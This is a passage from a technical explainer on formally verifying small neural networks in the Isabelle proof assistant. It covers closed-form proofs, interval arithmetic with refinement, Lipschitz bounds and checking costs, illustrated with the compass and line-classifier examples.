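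For the labels, they use a test that compares only the position of the largest output with the position of the largest entry in the label. They describe it as a weaker check, suitable for the many classifiers whose outputs are not normalized. The test fails if the network misclassifies even one example, so a user with an imperfect network has to leave out the misclassified examples. The comparison with TensorFlow's predictions does not require leaving them out, because a faithful import should repeat TensorFlow's mistakes too.

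The line classifier passes the label test on a small labelled set. The theories also import `expectations.txt`, but no lemma uses it.

Brucker and Stell claim too much when they write in the commentary that three lemmas show that the network in Isabelle computes the same prediction as the one in TensorFlow. Only the lemma about stored predictions compares the two networks, and it covers only the inputs in the file. The label lemma compares the Isabelle network's predictions with the correct answers, and the third concerns the gap between the largest output and the next largest.

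Rounding also affects this network differently from compass. Its hidden units return only 0 or 1, so a rounding error usually disappears. But if a weighted sum is very close to a threshold, the error can change an output by 1. For example, if a picture's first three pixels are 0 and its last is 0.31250001, the exact sum is 5.00000016, because the last pixel has weight 16. This is just above the first threshold, 5, and the Isabelle network classifies the picture as "horizontal line". In float32 arithmetic, the pixel rounds to 0.3125 and the sum is exactly 5, so the same network classifies it as "no line". A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the outputs does not cover this difference, and a test file would reveal it only if it contained such an unusual input.

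For ordinary inputs, agreement on the test file is good evidence that the import worked, because most errors in the weights or thresholds would change some answer. But the file contains only a sample of inputs, and the two programs can agree on an answer that isn't sensible. For example, the network correctly finds a horizontal line in the picture with the pixels 1, 1, 0, 0, but if the last pixel changes from 0 to 0.07, the answer becomes "no line". The theorem about the original picture is still true, but it does not cover the altered one.

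### The digit classifier

Brucker and Stell published the formalization and case studies for their 2023 paper's digit classifier separately on Zenodo, a public archive for research data.

The digit classifier did not become part of the later library, the Archive of Formal Proofs entry *Neural Networks*. The entry's page lists 24 theories, including six examples, all about compass or the line classifier. When Isabelle changes, the archive's maintainers therefore rerun the point checks for these two small networks but not those for the digits. Anyone who wants to repeat the digit results has to start from the Zenodo files, probably with a version of Isabelle from when those files were released.

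## Proving properties for ranges of inputs

Running a network gives its answer for one input, but robustness to noise involves infinitely many inputs. Even if pixels were limited to 32-bit numbers, each would have more than a billion possible values between 0 and 1, so there would be about 10³⁶ possible four-pixel pictures.

Testing both ends of a range doesn't prove a property for the whole range either. If the first three pixels are white, the line classifier correctly outputs "no line" whether the last pixel is white or black. But it outputs "horizontal line" when that pixel is 0.375 and "vertical line" when it is 0.625.

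Several methods can help prove properties for ranges of inputs. A closed form replaces the network with a formula, so that a proof in Isabelle can cover all inputs at once. Interval evaluation runs the network on ranges of values instead of single numbers, and splitting the ranges makes the result more precise. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the outputs can change when the input changes slightly.

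### The closed form of the line classifier

Stell describes closed-form verification as symbolic execution, which means running the network on variables instead of numbers. For the line classifier, the variables are the four pixels x₃, x₂, x₁ and x₀, read row by row from the top left. The result depends on them only through one weighted sum:

y = 2(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀)

Write s(t) for 1 if y > t, and 0 otherwise. Brucker and Stell prove that the three outputs are:

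- no line: 1 − s(5) + s(7) − s(9) + s(11) − s(19) + s(21) − s(23) + s(25)
- horizontal line: s(5) − s(7) + s(23) − s(25)
- vertical line: s(9) − s(11) + s(19) − s(21)

The lemma also covers lists that don't have four entries, for which the network returns `None`. The proof unfolds the definitions of the layers and activation functions and splits into cases by list length. The user has to supply the formula, which Isabelle then checks. To find one for another network, a user can run the simplifier on a prediction with variable pixels and read off the resulting expression.

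The network's 131 parameters have shrunk to four weights and eight thresholds. The answer for any picture follows from this table:

| y | Answer |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | No line |
| Above 5, up to 7 | Horizontal line |
| Above 7, up to 9 | No line |
| Above 9, up to 11 | Vertical line |
| Above 11, up to 19 | No line |
| Above 19, up to 21 | Vertical line |
| Above 21, up to 23 | No line |
| Above 23, up to 25 | Horizontal line |
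| Above 25 | No line |

The table shows that the network has in effect learned to number the sixteen black-and-white pictures. For each of them, y/2 is a whole number from 0 to 15 whose binary digits are the pixels. The four pictures with a line have the numbers 3, 5, 10 and 12, and the network classifies a picture as having a line when y/2 is close to one of these.

That works for black and white pictures but not for grey ones. The picture [0, 0, 0.75, 0] has a single dark grey pixel in the bottom left corner. Its sum is y = 2 · 4 · 0.75 = 6, the same as for [1, 1, 0, 0], so the network classifies it as a horizontal line. The network also classifies a picture whose four pixels are all 0.2 as a horizontal line, because its sum is 6 too. The library has no lemmas about these two pictures, but both results follow from its formula by arithmetic.

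### Which inputs have an answer, and which answers occur

Brucker and Stell mark the closed form as a rule for the simplifier, so later proofs use it automatically. One of these proofs shows that the network returns a result exactly when the input has four entries. The entries can be any real numbers, so the lemma also covers inputs that aren't valid images, such as those with pixel values of −3 or 100.

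Another lemma shows that every result is [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1], so the network always reports exactly one class. The eight yes-or-no conditions have 256 combinations, most of which would give other outputs, but only the nine in the table are possible. For example, y cannot be both above 7 and at most 5.

Brucker and Stell derive from this lemma that the largest output always exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. For a classifier with less tidy outputs, such a gap shows how clear each decision is.

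Under the definition for matrices, the gap can be positive even when two classes tie for first place. This definition removes the largest value from the set of outputs and takes the maximum of what is left. A set contains each value only once, so the outputs [1, 1, 0] would have a gap of 1. A user who wants to rule out ties has to prove separately that there are none. For the line classifier, the lemma about the three possible results already rules them out.

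None of these properties guarantees that an answer is correct. For example, the network's answer for [0, 0, 0.75, 0] is wrong even though it is unambiguous, with a gap of 1.

### How much noise the line classifier tolerates

The library has four range lemmas, one on robustness for each of the four pictures with a line. By the lemma for [1, 1, 0, 0], the output is [0, 1, 0] whenever x₃ and x₂ are between 0.96 and 1 and x₁ and x₀ are between 0 and 0.04.

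The closed form turns this into a question about y. Suppose noise of at most ε lightens the two black pixels and darkens the two white ones. Lightening x₃ and x₂ lowers y, and darkening x₁ and x₀ raises it:

- The smallest possible value is y = 2(1 − ε) + 4(1 − ε) = 6 − 6ε.
- The largest possible value is y = 6 + 8ε + 16ε = 6 + 24ε.

The label stays "horizontal line" as long as 5 < y ≤ 7. The lower limit requires ε < 1/6 and the upper limit requires ε ≤ 1/24, so the label doesn't change for ε up to 1/24, or about 0.0417. With the library's value of ε = 0.04, y stays between 5.76 and 6.96.

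The same calculation gives the exact margins for all four pictures. Black and white pixels have separate margins because they change y in opposite directions. The last column contains the library's lemmas, and the two columns before it are derived from the published formula.

| Picture | y | White pixels may rise to | Black pixels must stay above | Proved in the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0, 0] | 6 | 1/24 ≈ 0.0417 | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 | White up to 0.04, black from 0.96 |
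| [1, 0, 1, 0] | 10 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 9/10 = 0.9 | White up to 0.05, black from 0.95 |
| [0, 1, 0, 1] | 20 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 19/20 = 0.95 | White up to 0.1, black from 0.96 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 24 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 23/24 ≈ 0.958 | White up to 0.04, black from 0.96 |

The bounds 0.05 and 0.1 for white pixels in the second and third lemmas are the best possible. Other bounds leave room for stronger lemmas. For example, a user could lower the bound on black pixels for [1, 1, 0, 0] from 0.96 to 0.84.

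All four lemmas assume that pixels stay between 0 and 1. Without this assumption, noise of 0.04 could turn [1, 1, 0, 0] into [1.04, 1.04, 0.04, 0.04], which has y = 7.2 and counts as "no line".

The library has no noise lemmas for the twelve black-and-white pictures without a line, and the figure of 0.04 does not hold for all of them. Noise of 0.04 on the white pixels of [0, 1, 0, 0] gives [0.04, 1, 0.04, 0.04], which raises y from 4 to 5.04, and the network then classifies the picture as a horizontal line. The label of [1, 0, 1, 1] also changes, because lightening its black pixels by 0.04 lowers y from 26 to 24.96. Checking all sixteen pictures shows that these two have the smallest margins. Noise below 1/26, or about 0.0385, never changes the label of a black-and-white picture.

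### Running the network on intervals

A closed form this short is unusual. Interval evaluation needs no formula for the whole network. Instead of a number, each pixel is an interval, and the network calculates with intervals from layer to layer. The basic rules are:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the products ac, ad, bc and bd.

The intervals' endpoints are ordinary numbers, so Isabelle can evaluate the result by running a program. A single calculation can then check a claim about infinitely many pictures, provided that the calculated intervals contain all the outputs.

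Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, prove a theorem that guarantees this. It concerns a function f on real numbers and a function F on intervals, and makes two assumptions:

- F is an interval extension of f. On an interval with a single point, F gives the same result as f: F([x, x]) = [f(x), f(x)].
- F is inclusion isotonic. A smaller interval has a smaller result: if X ⊆ Y, then F(X) ⊆ F(Y).

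For every x in X, f(x) lies in F(X). Since [x, x] ⊆ X and F is inclusion isotonic, F([x, x]) ⊆ F(X). Since F is an interval extension, F([x, x]) contains f(x), and therefore so does F(X).

Composing functions preserves both properties. Brucker and Stell also prove that addition, subtraction and multiplication of intervals are inclusion isotonic. A network is a chain of these operations and activation functions, so it is enough to check each activation function once. In the thesis, Stell proves both properties for neural network computations.

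An activation function can be extended to intervals by applying it to the two endpoints only. Brucker and Stell call this the natural extension and show that it is inclusion isotonic for affine functions, which have the form ax + b. It is also correct for functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, sigmoid and the binary step. For other functions it can be wrong, even though it always meets the first assumption. For example, the square function maps both endpoints of [−1, 1] to 1, so the natural extension gives [1, 1], which omits 0² = 0. Among the supported activation functions, it can fail for swish and gelu because they decrease before they increase.

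For the line classifier, intervals confirm the lemma about [1, 1, 0, 0]. With noise of 0.04, y lies in [5.76, 6.96]. This interval lies strictly between 5 and 7, so every step function has a definite value, and the outputs are exactly 0, 1 and 0.

The hand-written compass network in the theories for the layer encodings is a more typical example. Suppose that each pixel of the northwest picture can be off by 0.1, so that black pixels lie in [0.9, 1] and white ones in [0, 0.1]. A calculation from the published weights gives these intervals:

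| Value | Without noise | With noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.751 | [0.382, 1.004] |
| Hidden unit 2 | −2.479 | [−2.602, −1.872] |
| Hidden unit 3 | −1.092 | [−1.202, −0.765] |
| Northwest | 5.444 | [3.888, 5.967] |
| Northeast | −0.393 | [−1.200, 0.569] |
| Southeast | 0.258 | [−0.641, 1.038] |
| Southwest | −4.509 | [−4.872, −3.293] |

The northwest output is at least 3.888 and no other output exceeds 1.038, so the answer is northwest for every picture in this range.

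The published library supplies only part of what such a proof needs. Its noise lemmas for the line classifier all use the closed form, and it uses intervals only in the comparison with TensorFlow's stored outputs. Stell's thesis lists another Archive of Formal Proofs entry, *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks*, as still to be submitted. Until such an entry is available, users may have to define the interval version of their network themselves.

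### Why intervals lose precision

Interval evaluation never misses a possible output, but it can include impossible ones. For the compass example, it can prove that the label stays the same for noise up to about 0.222. Beyond that, the intervals for northwest and southeast overlap and the proof fails, although the label actually stays the same up to about 0.350. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the difference between two outputs is too, and its smallest value is easy to find.

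The loss occurs because intervals don't record how values depend on each other. The northwest output is lowest when the second and third hidden values are high, while the southeast output is highest when the same two values are low. No picture can meet both conditions, but interval evaluation allows for the combination.

The effect is stronger when many terms should cancel. If every pixel given to the line classifier can be anything from 0 to 1, interval evaluation gives [0, 1] for each of the eight step functions. It then gives [−3, 5] for the "no line" output and [−2, 2] for the other two, although each output is actually always 0 or 1. Interval evaluation therefore cannot prove that the answer is unambiguous for every picture.

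Division can fail altogether. The Taylor polynomial 1 + v + v²/2, for example, is never below 1/2. For v in [−2, 0], though, interval arithmetic gives

1 + [−2, 0] + [0, 4]/2 = [−1, 3].

This interval contains 0, so the usual rule for division does not apply, and a layer that divides by this value has no result. The interval entry has extended versions for such cases, which allow infinite endpoints or several intervals at once.

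Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) write in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* that overestimation severely limits the usefulness of interval arithmetic for ReLU networks. One response is to record more about each value than its two endpoints. A monograph by Singh and several co-authors (2025) describes how to design these richer representations, as part of a family of methods called abstract interpretation. Brucker and Stell's entry instead keeps ordinary intervals and makes them smaller.

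### Splitting the range into smaller pieces

Refinement divides the input interval X into N pieces of equal width, applies F to each piece and takes the smallest interval containing all the results. Brucker and Stell measure the loss of precision by the excess width, which is the width of the calculated interval minus the width of the true range of outputs.

Their theorem adds a third assumption to the two above: there is a constant C such that the width of F(X) is at most C times the width of X, for X and for the pieces. The function f must also be Lipschitz continuous on the range. Each piece then has an excess width of at most

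C · width(X) / N.

Another lemma shows that combining the pieces at most doubles this bound. Using ten times as many pieces therefore reduces the bound to a tenth, and with enough pieces the result is as precise as the user likes. This convergence is the main result of the entry. *Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification* (Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell, 2024) also presents this result.

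A tiny network shows the theorem at work. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and an output that adds them. The output is always 1. Interval evaluation on [0, 1] gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. With N pieces, every piece gives [1 − 1/N, 1 + 1/N]:

| Pieces | Calculated interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] |
| 2 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| 10 | [0.9, 1.1] |
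| 100 | [0.99, 1.01] |

To prove that the output exceeds 0.95, a user needs 21 pieces. Splitting also solves the earlier problem with division. With [−2, 0] split into five pieces, the lower bound for 1 + v + v²/2 is 0.12, so the bounds no longer include 0.

The theorem is about functions with one input. With more inputs, the user has to split each of them, and the number of boxes grows very fast. For the hand-written compass network, a calculation gives:

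| Pieces per pixel | Boxes | Noise that intervals can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.272 |
| 4 | 262,144 | 0.306 |
| Exact answer | – | 0.350 |

Splitting every pixel range is already awkward with nine pixels. It is infeasible for a picture with 28 × 28 pixels, where halving each range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. A user could instead split the ranges of only the few pixels that matter most, or split only the boxes for which the proof fails.

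Stell writes that refinement converges to arbitrary accuracy. This holds under the theorem's assumptions, but the line classifier does not meet them because its step functions jump. However finely the boxes are split, some still contain pictures on both sides of a threshold, and in each of those boxes two outputs have the interval [0, 1].

### Lipschitz bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. Brucker and Stell prove that ReLU, the identity and softplus have Lipschitz constant 1, so for a dense layer that uses one of these functions, the norm of its weights is a Lipschitz constant.

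The theorem for a whole network concerns a set U of inputs and has two assumptions:

- Every layer is Lipschitz continuous on U, each with some constant of its own.
- Every layer maps U into itself.

The second assumption is necessary because each layer's Lipschitz constant is only valid on U, and each layer receives the outputs of the previous one. Users of ReLU networks can satisfy it by choosing U to be the set of all vectors. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant on all real numbers, so a network that uses it needs a bounded U, and the user must prove that every layer's outputs stay within U.

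The conclusion is only that the network has some Lipschitz constant. This shows that its output has no jumps, but calculating a noise margin requires a value for the constant. The product of the layers' constants is one valid value, since Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed. The user has to derive it from the theorems about single layers.

For a classifier, L must be combined with the lead of the largest output. If the output vector moves by a distance d, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2 · d. The predicted class therefore stays the same for every input within a distance r, provided that

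√2 · L · r < lead.

In the hand-written compass network, the weights of the two layers have norms of about 4.320 and 4.000, so L ≈ 17.28. (Padding the weight matrices with zeros to make them square does not change their norms.) For the northwest picture, the lead is 5.444 − 0.258 = 5.186, which gives r ≈ 0.212. If each of the nine pixels changes by at most ε, the picture moves by at most √9 · ε = 3ε, so the guarantee covers noise of up to about 0.070 per pixel, a fifth of the exact margin.

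Multiplying norms is pessimistic because it assumes that the noise points in the direction that the first layer stretches most, and that the result points in the direction that the second layer stretches most. The library's norm can also be considerably larger than the greatest stretch of the matrix. Each further layer adds another factor, so the guarantee usually weakens with depth.

The line classifier has no Lipschitz constant, because two pictures on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close and still have the outputs [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0].

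Brucker and Stell also prove a version for a single dense layer in which the input stays fixed and the weights change. The output changes by at most the product of the activation function's Lipschitz constant, the norm of the input and the size of the change in the weights. This could help bound the effect of the small rounding errors that the import introduces into the weights.

### Choosing between the methods

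For networks with only identity activations, such as compass, the closed form is the best choice, because there are no cases to distinguish and the margins are exact.

With step functions or ReLU, the number of cases limits the method. Each unit behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether its weighted sum is positive, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The line classifier's eight conditions produce only nine cases because they all compare the same sum y with different thresholds.

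If each unit has its own weights, the count depends on the number of inputs too. A hidden layer of n units with m inputs divides the space of inputs into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Sixteen units with four inputs can have 2,517 regions, and 100 units with four inputs can have about 4.1 million. If there are at least as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ combinations are possible, which for 100 units is about 10³⁰.

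The formula itself needs only one "if" or "max" per unit, as long as it names intermediate results, as the line classifier's formula does with y. Without names, the expression for each unit of the second layer would contain a copy of the whole first layer. The number of cases becomes a problem when a proof has to go through them one by one.

The table compares the methods. The noise levels are for the northwest picture and the hand-written compass network. They come from calculations with the network's weights, not from lemmas in the library.

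| | Closed form | Intervals | Intervals with splitting | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise covered | 0.350 | 0.222 | 0.306 with 262,144 boxes | 0.070 |
| Precision | Exact | Worse with depth and wide ranges | As good as desired for Lipschitz continuous networks | Usually the weakest |
| Work for the user | Find the formula, then mostly one-line proofs | Define the interval version once, then run it | Also choose how to split | Bound each layer's norm and combine the bounds |
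| Suitable networks | Identity layers, or few piecewise units | Larger networks with small input ranges | Few inputs | Continuous activation functions |
| Main obstacle | Number of cases | Overestimation | Number of boxes | Loose constants, no step functions |

Stell describes interval analysis as the scalable approach. Analysing one box takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs, one for each endpoint, so it is a sensible first attempt for a network with many units. The advantage of a Lipschitz bound is that the user proves the constant L only once. It applies to every picture, so calculating the margin for a new picture requires only that picture's lead.

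A proof can also combine intervals with a closed form. On a small range of inputs, interval evaluation often shows that most units can behave in only one way. The simplifier can then replace those units with plain weighted sums, so the proof needs case distinctions only for the few that remain.

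## Checking times and the network sizes they allow

The library's manual and example theories give no running times for importing a network, proving it well formed or running it. Brucker and Stell say only that `eval` is "much faster" than the alternatives in many scenarios, and that the list encoding is the version "optimised for execution". The largest network in the library is the line classifier, with 131 parameters.

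The Isabelle 2011 benchmarks imply that the simplifier took at least 630 times as long as `eval`. But those tests are much older than the library, and the ratio may be quite different for neural networks.

Without timings, the best guide to the cost of a larger network is to count the operations it needs.

### Operations in one prediction

A dense layer with m inputs and n units needs m·n multiplications. One prediction takes 39 multiplications for compass (9·3 + 3·4) and 112 for the line classifier (4·16 + 16·3). A common beginner's network for handwritten digits has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28×28 picture), 128 hidden units and 10 outputs. It needs 784·128 + 128·10 = 101,632 multiplications, about 2,600 times as many as compass.

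Each of these is a multiplication of fractions. Isabelle computes a/c · b/d with two integer multiplications and a/c + b/d with three, and after each operation it divides out the greatest common divisor (gcd). The list encoding performs one addition for each product and one for each bias. This gives the following totals, where the digit network is only a yardstick and not an example from the library:

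| | Compass | Line classifier | Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 46 | 131 | 101,770 |
| Multiplications, lists or matrices | 39 | 112 | 101,632 |
| Multiplications, digraph | 124 | 243 | 1,004,810 |
| Integer multiplications, lists | 216 | 617 | 508,574 |
| Gcd computations, lists | 85 | 243 | 203,402 |

The digraph encoding needs more multiplications than the list encoding because it recomputes the hidden layer for every output. With a second hidden layer of 128 units, the digit network would need 118,016 multiplications with lists and about 129 million with the digraph. The digraph encoding is therefore unsuitable for networks of this size, whatever the evaluation method.

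Half a million integer multiplications are not many for `eval`. Brucker and Stell's library loads Isabelle's theory for the `approximation` method, which makes generated programs use ML's built-in integers. Normalization still calculates with Isabelle's own binary numbers, so it is slower at every multiplication as well as at handling terms.

The same calculation looks impractical with `code_simp`. Even if each integer multiplication took only 100 rewriting steps, the digit network would need over 50 million steps, each producing its own theorem, not counting the gcds. None of the example theories, not even compass, runs a network with `code_simp`.

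### How exact fractions grow

The number of operations predicts the running time fairly well for floating-point numbers, which all have the same length. It is a worse predictor for exact fractions because they get longer from layer to layer.

Multiplying a number with p decimal places by one with d places gives up to p + d places, and adding numbers doesn't increase the maximum. If the inputs have p places and all weights and biases have at most d, the values after k dense layers therefore have at most

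p + k·d

places. This holds for the identity and for ReLU, which pass numbers on unchanged or replace them with 0.

In compass, the longest parameters have nine places. For the northwest picture, whose pixels are all 0 or 1, the first hidden value is 826468387/10⁹. The northwest output has twice as many places:

1.096693766482075955 = 219338753296415191 / 200000000000000000

The intermediate results are even longer. To add two fractions with the denominator 10¹⁸, Isabelle first forms a fraction with the denominator 10³⁶ and then reduces it. Euclid's algorithm for the gcd takes about 35 divisions for two typical 18-digit numbers.

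In a network with many layers of equal size, the values get longer in proportion to the depth, and so does the time it takes to multiply them by a weight of fixed length. The total time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, though this hardly matters for two or three layers.

The line classifier avoids the growth because its hidden units return only 0 or 1, so its second layer starts again with the shortest possible numbers. The same would happen after every step layer in a deeper network.

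The Isabelle version also affects how many decimal places the numbers have. In Brucker's example on the mailing list, the first bias of compass had 18 decimal places after import in Isabelle 2025 and has nine in Isabelle 2025-1. The outputs had up to about 35 places in the older version and have up to 18 in the newer one. Any timing of an imported network should therefore include the Isabelle version.

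Small weights lengthen the fractions more than larger weights with the same number of significant digits. A weight of 0.000012345678 has eight significant digits but 12 decimal places, and it can lengthen every later value that depends on it. Large networks usually have some weights like this.

The inputs can add more digits than the weights do. The manual recommends writing data files with NumPy's `savetxt`, which by default prints 18 digits after the decimal point in scientific notation. A grey pixel of 0.05, stored as a 32-bit number, reaches Isabelle as 0.05000000074505805969, with 20 decimal places. In a network like compass, the outputs could then have 38 places instead of 18. With a shorter format, such as `fmt="%.2f"`, the pixel would be 0.05 and the outputs would have at most 20 places. The user should then read the rounded inputs back into TensorFlow before computing the predictions,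 so that both programs receive the same picture.

Rounding the weights helps in the same way. If someone rounds every parameter to two decimal places before exporting the network, the newer Isabelle should import a weight of 0.67 as 67/100, because its ML compiler prints the shortest decimal that identifies the number. With black-and-white pixels, the outputs of a two-layer network would then have only four decimal places. Rounding changes the network, so its accuracy has to be tested again.

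### Taylor activations and other divisions

Activation functions that divide make the fractions much longer. If a network only adds and multiplies decimals, every denominator divides a power of ten, so a sum needs a denominator no longer than the longest among its terms. Division gives each unit its own denominator, so a sum can need a longer denominator than any of its terms.

Suppose the hidden layer of compass used the Taylor version of sigmoid with n = 2 instead of the identity. Its formula simplifies to

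sigmoidtaylor 2 v = 2 / (4 − 2v + v²).

For the northwest picture, the first hidden unit has v = 0.826468387, and its new value is

2,000,000,000,000,000,000 / 3,030,113,220,710,381,769 ≈ 0.660.

This fraction is in lowest terms. The other two hidden values have denominators of 17 and 18 digits. The three denominators share few or no factors, so the denominator of their weighted sum is roughly the product of all three, with about 53 digits. Adding the bias brings it to about 60 digits, compared with 18 for the original network.

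The degree n and the number of units both multiply the length of the numbers, because the polynomial contains vⁿ, which has n times as many decimal places as v, and the next layer combines the denominators of all the units. In the digit network with black-and-white pixels and weights of nine decimal places, each hidden value would have a denominator of about 19 digits for n = 2. An output that depends on all 128 hidden values could have a denominator of about 2,400 digits.

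A second hidden layer of the same kind would square numbers of that length and again combine 128 different denominators, so the output denominators could have more than 600,000 digits. Exact evaluation is therefore realistic for one wide layer with a Taylor sigmoid, but not for several in a row.

Softsign, v / (|v| + 1), has the same problem even without a Taylor polynomial, but the problem is milder because softsign doesn't raise v to a power. Hard_sigmoid is harmless because its middle section, 0.2v + 0.5, adds at most one decimal place.

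Rounding after each layer would keep the numbers short, but the result would no longer be exact. Intervals make rounding safe, because a program can round the lower end down and the upper end up. The interval calculation in LeanCert's *Verified Neural Network Propagation*, part of a library for the proof assistant Lean, takes the precision as a parameter, apparently for this purpose. Its soundness theorem guarantees that the true outputs lie in the calculated intervals at every precision the theorem allows.

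### What the import costs

Before anyone can run a network, Isabelle has to define it and prove that it is well formed. The time these steps take depends on the encoding and has little to do with the number of multiplications.

The digraph encoding creates a separate constant for every vertex and edge. For compass, it creates 20 neuron definitions (including inputs and outputs) and 43 edge definitions, and Isabelle stores a theorem for each. The digit network would have 932 vertices and 101,642 edges, so the import would create more than 100,000 constants before it defined the graph.

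Isabelle must also check that no two edges share the same source and target. If it compares each new edge with all the earlier ones, it makes 903 comparisons for compass and about 5.2 billion for the digit network. A better algorithm could avoid most of these comparisons, but someone would have to prove it equivalent to the simple check.

The list encoding needs only seven main constants for compass: four layers, the sequence of layers, the table of activation functions and the network itself. The digit network would need the same seven, but they would be very large. Isabelle stores the numerator and denominator of each weight as terms made of binary digits. At about 54 digits per parameter, the network's weights and biases come to some 5.5 million digits, or about twice that with the longer fractions of Isabelle 2025.

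Proving that such a list network is well formed involves counting the weights but no arithmetic on them. An evaluator that compiles the network still has to process the layer definitions, including the weights.

The same applies to later proofs with `eval`. Isabelle generates and compiles a new program for each call, so for a large network, preparing the program may take longer than running it once. The theories for compass prove the four class labels in four separate lemmas, each with its own `eval`. This is fine for four pictures and 46 parameters. It would be better with a large network to put all the pictures into one statement, as Brucker and Stell do when they compare a whole file of predictions, so that Isabelle compiles the network only once.

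Automatic testing gives authors another reason to keep their examples small. Servers in Munich test the Archive of Formal Proofs after every change to Isabelle or the archive, according to slides from EuroProofNet, a European research network on formal proofs. These tests leave out sessions in a group called `very_slow`, so an example in that group would be checked less regularly.

### Running a network and reasoning about it

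A prediction for a fixed picture needs only one pass through the weights, but a proof with variable pixels has to cover all of the network's possible behavior, so such proofs are limited to much smaller networks.

The table compares the work for the line classifier with that for the digit network, assuming that the digit network uses ReLU in its hidden layer and the identity in its output layer:

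| Task | Line classifier | Digit network |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 112 multiplications | 101,632 multiplications |
| One box of pictures, with intervals | About 224 | About 203,000 |
| Sums of squares for a Lipschitz bound | Not applicable | 101,632, once for all pictures |
| Weight–pixel products in an expression without intermediate names | 192 | 1,003,520 |
| Cases in a symbolic proof | 9 | Up to 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 · 10³⁸ |
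| Boxes after halving every pixel range | 16 | 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ |

The first three tasks involve only known numbers. Ignoring the length of the fractions, the work grows with the number of weights, so `eval` can probably handle networks much larger than those in the library. This supports Stell's description of interval analysis as scalable, as long as one box is enough. However, the result can be too imprecise to prove anything, and a faster computer would not make it more precise.

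A Lipschitz bound uses the norm of each weight matrix, which is a square root and usually irrational. The user can avoid the root by choosing a rational number C and proving that the sum of the squared weights is at most C². This proof is again a calculation with known fractions, and for ReLU or identity layers it doesn't depend on the input pictures.

Symbolic proofs become difficult at much smaller network sizes. The library's `predict_layer` proof method simplifies a prediction with a small set of rules, so the simplifier doesn't spend time on unrelated theorems. The import automatically adds the network's definitions to this set. But one rule replaces names for intermediate results with the expressions they stand for, so if the hidden values contain variables, each output gets its own copy of the whole hidden layer. The digit network would produce about a million products of a weight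 and a pixel, as many as the digraph encoding computes, and Isabelle would have to keep them all as terms.

Keeping the intermediate names avoids the copies but doesn't reduce the number of cases. A network with 20 hidden units and 20 inputs could have 2²⁰ cases, about a million. A proof that covers every case would become impractical at a few dozen hidden units, even though `eval` could easily run such a network.

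The number of parameters matters much less for these proofs. A network with only identity layers, such as compass, has a single case at any size.

### Measuring a new network

Someone who wants to use the library for a larger network has to measure it, and a single total would not be very informative. The useful distinction is between the import, the first evaluation and any further ones:

1. Import the network with `nn_proof_mode` set to `skip`. This measures reading the files and creating the definitions.
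2. Import it again with `eval`. The additional time is the cost of the proofs that the network is well formed.
3. Prove a statement about one picture with `eval`. This includes generating and compiling the program.
4. Prove the same kind of statement about 100 pictures in a single lemma. The difference from the previous step, divided by 99, is the time per additional picture.

Isabelle's build command prints the elapsed and processor time for each session (a group of theories built together), so putting each of the four steps in its own session times them separately. A sensible test starts with a narrow hidden layer and doubles its width several times. If the time for the import or the first evaluation rises much faster than the number of weights, the full network may not be worth attempting.

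The steps should all use the same inputs. A black-and-white picture is faster to evaluate than a grey one with 20 decimal places per pixel, so switching between them would distort the comparison.

### Networks in other proof assistants

Work in other proof assistants does not provide a direct benchmark, because most of it concerns different tasks. An early Coq project, Aleksandrov and Völlinger's *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (2023), is the closest to the closed-form proofs. It converts a whole network into a single piecewise affine function, which divides the input space into regions bounded by linear inequalities and has one formula of the form Mx + b for each region.

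The example network has two inputs and one layer of two ReLU units, with six parameters. One prediction takes four multiplications. Each unit has two possible formulas, so the layer divides the input space into up to four regions, and a layer of n units can produce up to 2ⁿ. The number of cases therefore grows in the conversion as it does in a symbolic proof in Isabelle.

Aleksandrov and Völlinger's method could not represent the line classifier. The method's regions include their boundaries, and two formulas must agree wherever their regions meet. ReLU satisfies this at 0, where both formulas give 0, but the binary step does not, because one formula gives 0 and the other gives 1. In return for this restriction, a user can pass the inequalities to `lra`, Coq's procedure for linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

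For a master's thesis, Remi Desmartin formalised fully connected and convolutional networks in Imandra, which combines interactive and automatic proving, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' profile *Remi Desmartin*. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at many positions in a picture, so it can need far more multiplications than it has parameters. Brucker and Stell's importer does not support such layers, so comparing its networks with Desmartin's by number of parameters alone would be misleading.

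Like the list encoding, LeanCert stores weights as lists of rows and checks the dimensions separately to keep the definitions simple. Its main network theorem covers interval evaluation of two ReLU layers of any size. A timing for it would be comparable to the timing of an interval calculation in Isabelle at the same precision, but not to that of an exact prediction for one picture.

TorchLean, the Lean library with the theorem about decoding 32-bit numbers, can run networks on graphics processors through an interface to code outside Lean, and it can check certificates for bounds on a network's outputs. A certificate contains intermediate bounds found by another program, so Lean only has to check that they are valid. This can take much less computation than searching for the bounds inside a proof assistant. The time to check a certificate excludes the search that produced it, unlike the time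 for an interval proof with `eval`, which includes the whole calculation.
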